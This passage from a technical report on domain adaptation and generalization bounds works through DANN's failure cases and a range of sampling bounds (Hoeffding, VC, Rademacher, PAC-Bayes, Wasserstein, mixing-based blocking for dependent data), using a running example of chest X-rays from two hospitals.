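Johansson and colleagues also tested whether alignment does harm when the source already covers the target. The source was the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and the target was the same collection with more and more digit classes removed. Training on the source alone should work well here, but DANN's target error rose steadily as the source and target label frequencies moved apart. In a second test, the target was digits on photographic backgrounds. DANN helped when few classes were missing but did no better than source-only training once enough were missing.

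They then kept DANN's representation fixed and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. The refitted classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. The representation therefore held enough information to tell the digits apart, and the errors arose because the classifier learned from the source did not match where the target digits lay in it.

### When alignment helps

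Alignment can still work in some cases despite these results. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results for the transfer from plain digits to digits on photographs, where accuracy was more than 55% with source training alone, more than 80% with unlabelled target images, and more than 95% with target labels. Importance weighting could not have produced the gain from unlabelled images, because the two domains have practically no images in common. The digits keep their shape when the background changes, so a representation of the shape is both invariant and sufficient for predicting the label.

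Alignment succeeds if the embeddings for each label have the same distribution in both domains and the labels are equally frequent in both. The joint distributions of embeddings and labels are then identical, so every classifier on the embeddings has the same error in both domains. If only the label frequencies differ, the team can weight each source example by the ratio of its label's target frequency to its source frequency, provided it knows or can estimate the target frequencies. The map that reversed the labels violates the condition because it aligns the overall distributions of embeddings but not the distributions for each label. A team without target labels has to justify the condition from what it knows about the images.

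A few target labels make a large difference. In the reversed example, a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong, so a single labelled target point would reveal the problem. Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, study this setting, with many source labels and few target labels. The algorithms they analyse may use a separate map for each domain and minimize

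(1 − α) · source loss + α · target loss + β · distance between the embeddings

where the losses are averages over the labelled examples. The paper bounds the expected target loss by the weighted training loss and the distance between the aligned domains. For networks that use either the maximum mean discrepancy or an adversarial network as the distance, the number of examples that suffices grows at most with the square of the network's depth and of its width. Doubling the depth thus raises this sufficient number about fourfold, although a particular network may need far fewer.

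The analysis also implies that α, the weight on the target loss, should be proportional to the square root of the number of labelled target examples. The team would double this weight if it had four times as many readings from B, and keep it low if it had very few, because a flexible network could otherwise fit those readings by chance.

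## Computing the sampling term for independent data

The team has to assume a label term, but it can calculate the sampling term. If the X-rays are independent draws from their hospital's distribution, probability theory limits how far a sample average can be from its expectation, whatever that distribution is. A bound computed from data needs two such limits. One limits the gap between the training error and the source risk, and depends on A's labelled X-rays. The other limits the error in estimating the distance between the two hospitals' distributions from two samples of images. These limits can differ enormously in size for the same number of images, although they are easy to merge into one term.

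### One fixed model

Hoeffding's inequality gave the earlier limit for a model fixed in advance. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the model's losses on the sample, each between 0 and 1, with average R̂ and expectation R. The proof has three steps:

1. For any t > 0, R − R̂ ≥ ε means the same as exp(tn(R − R̂)) ≥ exp(tnε). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expectation divided by that level. The probability is therefore at most exp(−tnε) · E[exp(tn(R − R̂))].
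2. Because the draws are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors E[exp(t(R − Zᵢ))]. Each factor is at most exp(t²/8) for a loss between 0 and 1.
3. The resulting limit, exp(nt²/8 − tnε), is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The earlier version had ln(2/δ) because it limited errors in both directions.

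Suppose the team trains on 5,000 of its X-rays and tests on the other 1,000, where the classifier makes 40 mistakes. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality limits the classifier's error at A to 4% + 3.9% = 7.9%. The inequality allows for the most variable loss possible, but the loss varies much less when mistakes occur 4% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities and gives a limit of about 5.2% from the same 40 mistakes.

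### Why training needs a uniform limit

Step 2 fails if the team tests the classifier on its own training data, because every loss then depends on the whole sample. An extreme example is a table that stores the 6,000 X-rays with their verdicts and returns "no pneumonia" for every other image. Its training error is zero, so wrongly applying Hoeffding's inequality would limit its error on new images to 1.6%. If half the patients had pneumonia, it would actually misclassify about half of all new images.

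The remedy is the uniform limit described earlier. Counting the models was enough to measure the size of a class of 1,000, but an infinite class requires a different measure.

The VC dimension V, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on brightness have V = 1, because no threshold can call the darker of two images pneumonia and the brighter one healthy. Straight lines in a plane have V = 3. The number of parameters can be misleading, as Redko and colleagues show with a class of sine curves that has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. The bound they give is

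R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √( 4 · (V · ln(2en/V) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

for every h in the class. The expression V · ln(2en/V) replaces the logarithm of the number of models. A class with VC dimension V can label 2n images in at most (2en/V)^V different ways, and the proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only these labellings matter.

For V = 1,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.79, and the term is √(4 · 5,792/60,000) = 0.62. The bound therefore certifies an error of at most 62% for a classifier with no training errors. Reducing the term to 3 percentage points would take about 56 million examples. With 60,000 examples, the term exceeds 100% once V passes about 3,250. Breitholtz and Johansson note that the VC dimension of common networks grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of layers, up to a logarithm, so the bound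 is vacuous for modern networks.

### Fitting coin flips

The VC dimension covers the worst possible inputs. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the class can fit random labels on the inputs that actually occur. Let κ₁, …, κₙ be coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the models answer +1 or −1. In the convention of Redko and colleagues,

Rad(H) = E[ sup over h of (2/n) · (κ₁h(x₁) + … + κₙh(xₙ)) ]

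R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Rad(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the zero-one loss, half of Rad(H) is enough, because the loss equals (1 − y · h(x))/2 and so changes half as much as h does.

The two measures can differ widely. Hospital A's scanner produces 50 different brightness readings. If the class contains every possible rule for labelling them, 2⁵⁰ in all, then V = 50. Among 6,000 images, each reading occurs about 120 times. When the labels are coin flips, the best rule predicts the more common label at each reading, and on average it is right about 7.3 percentage points more often than it is wrong.

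| Method, for n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05 | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule (Hoeffding) | 1.6 points |
| Counting the 2⁵⁰ rules | 5.6 points |
| Half the Rademacher complexity, plus the last term | 8.9 points |
| VC dimension | 46.8 points |

Counting gives the tightest uniform bound here, and the VC formula is loose by a factor of eight. Rademacher complexity does better when the data are simpler than the class. For example, if all of A's images had one of only two readings, the Rademacher bound would fall from 7.3 points to 1.5, while the count and the VC dimension would stay the same.

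The team could estimate the complexity by replacing its labels with coin flips and retraining. An estimate from one sample needs an extra correction, and it is too low if training doesn't find the best fit. For large networks this is usually pointless, because they can often fit coin flips perfectly, which makes half the complexity 100%.

### Measuring how far training moved the model

PAC-Bayes bounds do not charge for the whole class. They compare two probability distributions over models: a prior π, which must not depend on the data, and a posterior ρ, which may depend on them in any way. The version that Breitholtz and Johansson adapt from David McAllester is

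E_ρ[R_S(h)] ≤ (1/γ) · E_ρ[R̂_S(h)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)n )

for any γ between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. To choose among k values of γ afterwards, it replaces δ by δ/k, which costs very little.

The left-hand side is the average error of a classifier that draws new weights from ρ for each prediction. Redko and colleagues explain that a majority vote of the models errs at most twice as often, because at least half of the models are wrong whenever the vote is wrong. The bound doesn't directly cover the single network the team trained.

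For networks, π and ρ are usually normal distributions around two settings of the weights, w₀ and w, with the same standard deviation s for every weight. Then

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²)

Suppose a network has a million weights, training moves each by 0.01 from its random starting value, and s = 0.03. The KL divergence is then 55,556. With n = 60,000, the penalty is at least 185%, whatever γ is. A larger s would reduce the penalty, but too much noise in the weights ruins the predictions.

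### Learning the prior from part of the data

The prior has to be independent only of the examples that evaluate the bound, so the team can learn it from others. Breitholtz and Johansson follow a 2021 method by Dziugaite and co-authors:

1. Set aside a random share α of the training data.
2. Train the network on that share for one epoch (one pass through it), and center the prior on the resulting weights.
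3. Continue from there on all the data, for five epochs in their experiments, and center the posterior on the final weights.
4. Evaluate the bound on the examples outside the share α.

The KL divergence now depends only on what changed after step 2. If each weight of the same network moves by 0.001 in step 3, the divergence falls from 55,556 to 556. Suppose α = 1/2, so 30,000 examples remain, and the randomized classifier errs on 4% of them. With γ = 0.7, the bound is 5.7% + 4.4% = 10.1%.

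A larger α gives a better prior but leaves fewer examples for evaluation. The opposite extreme from a random start is to skip step 3, which makes the divergence zero and the remaining examples an ordinary test set. Hoeffding's inequality would then add only 0.7 points to the error of the half-trained network. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore worthwhile only if training on the second half improves the network by more than the penalty.

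Importance weighting multiplies the penalty by β∞, the largest possible value of the weighted loss. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, so Breitholtz and Johansson divide the weighted loss by β∞ before applying the theorem and multiply the result by β∞ afterwards. With β∞ = 3, the penalty rises from 4.4 points to 13.3.

### Recent certificates for networks

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) makes its comparison in the space of data instead of the space of weights. For deep convolutional networks with up to 4.2 million parameters, trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it reports upper limits on the error of 8.8% to 9.4%. The networks' test errors were 0.8% to 1.0%. These limits are strong for ones computed from training images, but much looser than a limit computed from a test set. With a test error of 1.0%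 on 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 2.2%.

Bounds based on weights can be non-vacuous when the priors are learned from data, as Breitholtz and Johansson showed for digit images and chest X-rays. The paper also claims that such bounds remain vacuous because the penalty grows with the number of parameters, but the divergence above depends on how far the weights move.

Another approach is to compress the network. If a scheme fixed in advance can describe the network in 8,000 bits, it is one of at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ models, and counting those models gives a sampling term of 21.5 percentage points for 60,000 examples. The bound applies to the network reconstructed from the compressed description, so it is useful only if that network is still accurate.

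*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bounds a network's error without measuring its weights. It uses a simple substitute classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbours among the network's embeddings. If this classifier errs on 3% of images and the network disagrees with it on 2%, the network errs on at most 5%. The paper's certificate combines held-out error, agreement and the stability of training.

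Stability can also give a sampling term by itself. If removing one training example never changes the loss on any image by more than β, Redko and colleagues give the term

2β + (4nβ + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 60,000 and β = 1/60,000, this is 2.5 points. For β = 1/1,000 it is 121 points, so the bound is useful only if training is extremely stable.

### Estimating a distance from two samples

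None of this helps with the distance between the hospitals. For the HΔH-divergence, Redko and colleagues quote a correction for n unlabelled images from each hospital:

d_HΔH(S, T) ≤ d̂_HΔH + 4 · √( (2V · ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n )

The bound includes half of this sampling term. For thresholds and 6,000 images from each hospital, that half adds 12.2 percentage points to the mismatch term, although the actual mismatch between the two scanners is only 2%. For V = 1,000 and 60,000 images, it adds 125 points.

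The team can do much better, because a certificate needs only an upper limit on the distance. For any single function, the difference between the sample averages is correct on average. The supremum then picks whichever function chance has favoured, so a distance computed exactly from samples is, on average, at least as large as the true one. Replacing one image changes half the divergence by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent variables, then gives

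½ d_HΔH(S, T) ≤ ½ d̂_HΔH + √( ln(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 6,000 images, the correction is 2.2 points for every class, however rich. A flexible class still yields a poor bound, because d̂ itself is then near its maximum.

### W1 in many dimensions

The same argument works for W1. If no two inputs are more than D apart,

W1(S, T) ≤ W1(Ŝ, T̂) + D · √( ln(1/δ) / n )

where Ŝ and T̂ are the two samples. The correction is small in any dimension, but the sample distance W1(Ŝ, T̂) can be far too large.

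Take inputs uniform on a cube with d = 100 coordinates from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two inputs by their largest coordinate difference. The points within r of a given point fill a volume of at most (2r)^d, so n points have at most a share n(2r)^d of the cube within r of them. It follows that the average distance from a random input to the nearest of n points is at least

½ · n^(−1/d) · d/(d + 1)

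For a single point, this lower bound is 0.495, which a point at the center achieves. For a million points, n^(−1/d) is 10^(−0.06), or about 0.87, so the average distance is at least 0.43. A million points therefore reduce the average distance by at most 13% compared with one point at the center, wherever they are placed. Two samples of a million images each from the same hospital would have a W1 of at least 0.43 on average, so the team would measure a large shift even though both samples came from the same distribution.

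| | n^(−1/d) for n = 10⁶ | Increase in n needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| d = 10 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| d = 100 | 0.87 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ times |

The error of the sample W1 is of order n^(−1/d) for d above 2. *Estimating Certain Integral Probability Metric (IPM) Is as Hard as Estimating under the IPM* (Liang, 2019) gives the best worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. If the two densities have smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), this error is of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), up to a factor of ln ln n/ln n. With d = 100, β = 10 and a million points, that is 0.28, compared with 0.87 for the sample W1, ignoring constants. Achieving the lower error requires a smoothed estimate of each distribution, because the raw sample does not benefit from smoothness.

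The maximum mean discrepancy has no such problem. If k(x, x) ≤ K for every input, the expected squared distance between a distribution and its own sample is

( E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x, x′)] ) / n ≤ K/n

so the error is of order n^(−1/2) in every dimension. Breitholtz and Johansson use a correction of 2√(K/n) · (2 + √ln(4/δ)). With K = 1, it is 0.106 for 6,000 images and 0.008 for a million. The team still has to multiply it by the norm B of the expected loss, and nothing stops B from growing with the dimension. Liang's analysis shows why the kernel helps: sets of functions with smoothness of at least d/2 allow the n^(−1/2) rate, and Lipschitz functions have a smoothness of only 1.

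### Data with fewer effective dimensions

Real images occupy only part of the cube of possible pixel values. The upper Wasserstein dimension measures how many directions the data effectively vary in, from the number of small balls needed to cover nearly all of the probability. If halving the balls' diameter multiplies that number by about 2^k, the dimension is about k. For k above 2, the error of W1 with n images falls roughly like n^(−1/k), however many pixels the images have. For k = 5 and a million images, n^(−1/k) is about 0.06.

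Weed and Bach proved this result in 2019, and *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) relies on it. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen frequency. The paper's method reduces each calibration and test example to a single score, so it uses W1 between distributions on a line, where sampling error is small. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) applies the same dimension to two samples of different sizes. For X-rays, the team would have to estimate or assume k and the constants, and the team's certificate would depend on those values.

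### Why the risk estimate can still be fast

The estimate of A's risk can converge quickly even when W1 converges slowly. For a fixed L-Lipschitz loss, the gap between training error and source risk is at most L · W1(Ŝ, S). For the cube with L = 1 and a million examples, this bound is at least 43 percentage points, while Hoeffding's inequality limits the same gap to 0.12 percentage points for a loss between 0 and 1. The W1 bound is larger because it must hold for every L-Lipschitz function, including the one with the largest gap between its sample and source averages, and the loss of a fixed model is almost never that function.

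Gao, in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extends this to trained models. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model with the lowest loss on the worst distribution within a radius r of the sample. An earlier guarantee set r at order n^(−1/max(2, d)), so that the ball would contain the true distribution. Gao proves that a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, is enough under conditions on the losses and the distribution. The true distribution may then lie far outside the ball, but for every model at once,

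true loss ≤ worst loss within the ball + a remainder of order 1/n

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the worst expected loss over all distributions within W1 distance r of the training data is at most the training loss plus L · r. The rate for A's risk then no longer depends on the dimension, but the mismatch term still depends on the distance between A and B.

### Distance limits that use the data

General bounds on W1 must hold for the worst distribution on the whole space. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, use the sample to rule out most of these distributions. They cluster one part of the data into M regions, each with a representative point, and count how many examples from a separate part fall in each region. From these counts, they compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for each region's true probability. They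 then solve an optimization problem to find an upper bound on the distance from the M weighted points to any distribution consistent with the intervals. The method assumes the data lie in a known bounded set.

Their results on real data bound W2, and therefore also W1, which is never larger than W2. All inputs lie in a cube of side 1, and the confidence is 99.9999%.

| Data | Dimensions | Largest possible distance | General limit | Limit from the data |
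|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 50 | 7.1 | 11.77 | 0.53 |
| OCTMNIST, retinal scans | 784 | 28 | 58.87 | 6.92 |

The general bounds are vacuous because they exceed the largest distance between any two points of the cube. For W1 itself, the new bound was just over a quarter of the general one on uniform data in 100 dimensions.

Each limit covers only one distribution and its summary, so comparing two hospitals requires two limits. If both were 0.53, the team would add 1.06 to the distance between the two 100-point summaries, which a small linear program can compute. With 125,000 images from each hospital, the correction from McDiarmid's inequality would be only 0.07 at the same confidence. But that correction applies to the distance between the full samples, which already includes the upward error from sampling and requires a linear program with more than 15 billion variables.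 Both methods give valid limits on the distance between the hospitals' distributions, and either limit can be smaller.

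## Correcting the sampling term for dependent data

The sampling terms so far assume independent draws, but hospital data are often dependent. Suppose A's 6,000 X-rays come from 2,000 patients with three images each. A classifier that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread the other two, so the three images provide less information about its error rate than images of three different patients would. If the classifier always gets a patient's three images all right or all wrong, the team effectively has only 2,000 independent results.

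If the patients are independent of one another, the team can average the loss over each patient's three images and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 2,000 averages. For one fixed model and δ = 0.05, this raises the sampling term from 1.6 points to 2.7.

Data recorded in sequence are harder to handle because each observation may depend on the one before it. This dependence can run through the whole sequence, leaving no natural unit independent of the rest.

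### What correlation costs

Suppose the calibration of A's scanner wanders. Let X_t be the brightness of image t minus its long-run average, and let it follow a first-order autoregressive process,

X_t = 0.9 · X_{t−1} + independent noise

Neighbouring images then have a correlation of 0.9, and images k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. If each X_t has variance σ², the variance of the average of n images is

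(σ²/n²) · Σ 0.9^|s−t| ≈ (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 · (0.9 + 0.9² + …)] = 19σ²/n

where the first sum covers all pairs of times s and t. Independent images would give σ²/n. For estimating the average brightness, 10,000 images are therefore worth 10,000/19, or about 526, independent ones. This is their effective sample size. For a correlation ρ between neighbours, the factor is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so 10,000 images are worth 3,333 at ρ = 0.5 but only 50 at ρ = 0.99.

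The effective sample size also depends on what the team is averaging. If the noise is normal, the squares X_t² have a correlation of 0.81^k at lag k, and the 10,000 images estimate the average square about as precisely as 1,050 independent images would. For the error rate of a classifier whose errors depend little on brightness, the effective sample size may be close to 10,000.

A generalization bound has to hold with probability 1 − δ for every model in the class, and a variance is not enough to prove that. Two variables can also be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Most proofs therefore use a stronger measure of dependence than correlation.

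### Mixing coefficients

Mixing coefficients measure how much knowledge of the past changes the probabilities of later events. For a gap of k steps,

β(k) = average over pasts of [ sup { |P(A | past) − P(A)| : A an event at least k steps later } ]

The expression in brackets is the total variation distance between the distribution of the future given that past and its unconditional distribution. The coefficient φ(k) takes the largest value of this distance over all pasts instead of the average, so β(k) ≤ φ(k), as Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016) note in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*. A process is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows, and φ-mixing if φ(k) does.

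Suppose the scanner has two settings and switches between them with probability 5% after each image. Given the current setting, the probability that the scanner has the same setting k images later is ½ + ½ · 0.9^k, compared with ½ without that information. Both coefficients equal the difference, ½ · 0.9^k.

According to *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026), β(k) in linear systems with suitable noise is at most C · r^k, where r is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the system's matrix. For the wandering scanner, r is 0.9, so β(k) goes to zero exponentially. But φ(k) does not go to zero, as Karagulyan and Alquier (2025) point out in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*. φ has to allow for every starting value, and if the brightness starts a million standard deviations above average, it is still about 27 standard deviations above average after 100 steps. A theorem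 that requires φ-mixing therefore excludes one of the simplest models of a time series.

Even β-mixing can be too strict. Let X_t = (X_{t−1} + B_t)/2, where B_t is a coin flip with value 0 or 1. The influence of the starting value halves at every step. Yet given X₀, X_k can take only 2^k values, while its unconditional distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The set of those values has probability 1 given X₀ and probability 0 under the uniform distribution, so β(k) = 1 for every k. Total variation failed for the same reason in the example of the two scanners with even and odd readings.

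In 1999, Paul Doukhan and Sana Louhichi proposed a broader condition, weak dependence, that compares smooth functions instead of all events. *Phantom distribution functions for some stationary sequences* (2015) gives several versions. In θ-dependence,

|Cov(f(past), g(future))| ≤ v · Lip(g) · θ(r)

for all f and g with values between −1 and 1, where r is the gap and v is the number of future observations that g uses. The process is weakly dependent if θ(r) goes to zero. In the coin-flip process, θ(r) is at most 2^(−r). *Subsampling weakly dependent times series and application to extremes* (2010) lists such autoregressions with discrete noise as weakly dependent but not strongly mixing, a condition even weaker than β-mixing. The disadvantage is that g must be Lipschitz, so the zero-one loss needs a smooth substitute such as the margin loss.

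### Cutting the sequence into blocks

The standard way to use β-mixing is to cut the sequence into blocks and show that alternate blocks are almost independent of each other. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, assume a stationary process, one in which the joint distribution of a stretch of observations doesn't depend on when the stretch begins. Let Φ be the largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) over the class.

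1. Cut the n observations into 2μ blocks of length a, so that n = 2μa. Put the odd-numbered blocks in one group and the even-numbered ones in another.
2. The training error is the average of the errors on the two groups. If Φ exceeds ε on the whole sequence, it therefore exceeds ε on at least one group. By stationarity, the probability of this is at most twice the probability for the odd blocks.
3. Replace the odd blocks with independent blocks that have the same distribution. A gap of length a separates each block from the next, and Bin Yu proved in 1994 that the replacement changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a). Step 2 doubles this to 2(μ − 1)β(a).
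4. Apply McDiarmid's inequality to the μ independent blocks, treating each block as one observation.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad_μ(H) + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ),  where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)

Rad_μ(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on μ independent points. The penalty 2(μ − 1)β(a) is subtracted from the allowed failure probability δ, so the theorem gives no bound if the penalty is δ or more.

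Longer blocks reduce the penalty but leave fewer blocks. The table shows this for n = 10,000, β(a) = 0.9^a and δ = 0.05, without the complexity term. Where 2μa is below 10,000, the remaining observations are discarded.

| Block length a | Effective blocks μ | Probability penalty | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1.02 | No bound |
| 75 | 66 | 0.048 | 23.0 points |
| 85 | 58 | 0.015 | 18.7 points |
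| 100 | 50 | 0.003 | 19.3 points |
| 200 | 25 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 27.2 points |

With 526 independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality would give a sampling term of 5.3 points for one fixed model. Blocking gives a much larger term because step 4 allows a block's average loss to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, although an average over 85 observations usually varies much less. The complexity term also grows, because a network can fit random labels more easily on 58 images than on 10,000.

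Slow mixing loosens the bound further. If β(a) = 1/a, the best choice for the same 10,000 observations is about 10 blocks of length 500, and the last term is about 50 points.

*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) criticizes the drop from n to n/2a, which also loosens the complexity term. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes blocking as thinning the sample. Its bound needs far fewer examples under Dobrushin's condition, which requires the total influence of all other observations on any one of them to be below a fixed limit.

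Recent theorems for neural networks still use a reduced sample size. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) covers deep networks trained by gradient descent on data whose β(k) falls exponentially. Its main lemma uses blocks of length (ln n)² and replaces the n in a bound for independent data with n/(ln n)², which is about 118 when n = 10,000. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) proves guarantees for deep Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of actions from a sequence of its own experience. It assumes τ-mixing, a Wasserstein counterpart of β-mixing, and also replaces n with an effective sample size.

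### When the process drifts

Stationarity is a separate assumption from mixing. If hospital A gradually changes how it selects patients for X-rays, old images come from a different distribution, even if all the images are independent. Kuznetsov and Mohri drop stationarity and measure the drift between times t and T + 1 by

d(t, T + 1) = sup { |R_{T+1}(h) − R_t(h)| : h in H }

where R_t(h) is the expected loss at time t. Their bound for the next observation adds the average of d(t, T + 1) over the training period to the terms from blocking. The past is now the source and the next observation is the target, and the new term limits the transfer gap between them.

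The sampling term should have 2μ under the square root, as in Mohri and Rostamizadeh. The corollary for blocks of equal length has 8μ instead, which would halve the term, but its proof divides the effect of changing one block by T, the total number of observations, when the average covers only the T/2 observations in alternate blocks.

Suppose the discrepancy grows by 1 percentage point for every 1,000 images of age, β(a) = 0.9^a, and the team uses blocks of 100. We again leave out the complexity term.

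| Most recent images used | Sampling term | Average discrepancy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27.3 points | 2.5 points | 29.8 points |
| 10,000 | 19.3 points | 5 points | 24.3 points |
| 20,000 | 13.8 points | 10 points | 23.8 points |
| 40,000 | 9.9 points | 20 points | 29.9 points |

Beyond about 20,000 images, adding older ones makes the bound worse. Some loss from drift is unavoidable. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a result of Barve and Long that, if successive distributions can differ by γ, no learner can guarantee an error below the order of γ^(1/3). In this example γ is 0.00001, so the limit is about 2 percentage points, ignoring constants.

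The team can also give the observations unequal weights q_t. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) uses such weights in a bound that needs neither stationarity nor mixing. The bound compares the expected loss on the next observation, given everything so far, with the weighted average of the expected losses on past observations, each given what came before it. The difference between each loss and its conditional expectation has mean zero given the past, so sums of these differences stay small even without independence. The effective sample size is 1/Σq_t².

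They give the example of a process that moves between a fixed number of states, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose it is now in state 7 and has left state 7 on 500 of the past 10,000 steps. Weighting those 500 steps equally and ignoring the rest makes the discrepancy zero and gives an effective sample size of 500. In general, the team has to estimate the discrepancy. No record contains the next observation, so the estimate needs an assumption about how the future resembles some part of the past.

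This bound limits the error on the future that follows the observed record. The 2016 bound with β(a) instead limits the error averaged over all records that could have occurred, and Kuznetsov and Mohri prove that bounding this average requires mixing. In their construction, an initial coin flip decides whether every example is (x₁, y₁) or every example is (x₂, y₂). However long the record, the learner sees only one input and has to guess the label of the other. Its error averaged over both possible records can therefore be 50%, although it predicts the rest of its own record perfectly.

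### Calm and crisis

Some processes switch between regimes instead of drifting steadily. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studies a process with a calm and a crisis state. If a share π of the training data and a share p of the future data come from crises, then

future risk − training risk = (p − π) · (risk in a crisis − risk in calm)

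If a model errs on 5% of calm cases and 25% of crisis cases, its overall error rate rises from 7% to 13% when the share of crisis cases rises from 10% to 40%.

Poudel also replaces n with a number of nearly independent blocks. For the scanner that switches settings 5% of the time, the formula gives 100 blocks of length 100 from 10,000 observations. But there is no gap between neighbouring blocks, so the proof above justifies counting only 50 of them.

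In 25 years of stock-market index data, a penalty calculated with the actual future share of crises had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap between training and later error. A penalty calculated using only training data showed no significant correlation. One could therefore use this bound to explain a failure afterwards, but using it beforehand would require forecasting how often crises will occur.

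### Estimating dependence from one sequence

The blocking bound contains β(a), which the team does not know. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) reported that researchers never tested mixing assumptions and had no method for estimating the coefficients. It proposed the first estimator of β from a single sequence, using a finite-memory approximation. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) covers a much wider set of stationary processes with consistent estimators, which approach the true coefficients as the sequence grows. Karagulyan and Alquier object that these estimators come without confidence intervals, so they cannot support a bound with a stated probability. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) extends consistent estimation to a sum of φ coefficients, but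 consistency alone does not bound the error after 10,000 observations.

Even an estimator of β with a known error rate may converge too slowly to be useful. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, prove an expected error of order ln(n)/√n when the process has finitely many states. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.09 for n = 10,000. With 50 blocks of length 100, the penalty is 98 · β(100), so keeping it below 0.05 requires β(100) to be below about 0.0005. Estimating β(100) to that accuracy would take nearly two billion observations at this rate. In practice, the team has to estimate β at short gaps and assume how it falls at longer ones.

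For Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one, there is another route. Karagulyan and Alquier prove a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the pseudo-spectral gap γ, a measure of how quickly the chain forgets its past. For a loss between 0 and 1, any λ below n/10 fixed in advance, and a prior π and posterior ρ over models, it states that

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂] + 2λ(1 + 1/(nγ))/(n − 10λ) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) )/(λγ)

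For the scanner with two settings, γ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Suppose there is one fixed model, so the KL divergence is zero. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 220, the two added terms total 12.8 points, compared with 18.7 for the best block length in the earlier table.

When the chain has finitely many states, the team can estimate γ at a stated confidence level and compute the bound entirely from data. In simulations, this bound was almost as tight as the one that uses the true γ. The estimate becomes unreliable if some state is very rare, and chains with infinitely many states require strong further assumptions, such as an autoregressive form. The guarantee also assumes the Markov property, which may not hold for real X-ray records.

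### Data that stay dependent

In some data, such as long-memory processes, dependence decays too slowly for blocking to help. If observations k steps apart have a correlation of (1 + k)^(−0.2), then 10,000 of them estimate the mean about as precisely as 5 independent observations, and a million about as precisely as 11. Kuznetsov and Mohri note that common long-memory models may not mix at all, or may mix arbitrarily slowly.

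Rare regime changes have a similar effect. If the scanner switches settings once every 5,000 images on average, then β(a) = ½ · 0.9996^a, and the blocks would have to be longer than an entire record of 10,000 images.

Dependence between records from the same patient, or between near-duplicate documents, need not fall with distance in the sequence. A patient may return after two years, and copies of a news article can appear anywhere in a collection of web text, so no block length separates them. The remedy is to group the data by patient, or by cluster of similar documents, and use the number of groups as the sample size.

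Comparing a random split of the data with a split by patient can show whether dependence between images lowers the test error. A random split puts images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the patient's ribs. If its test error is 4% with a random split but 9% when each patient appears in only one set, the random split understated the error on new patients. For sequences, one can train on the earlier part, leave a gap and test on the later part.

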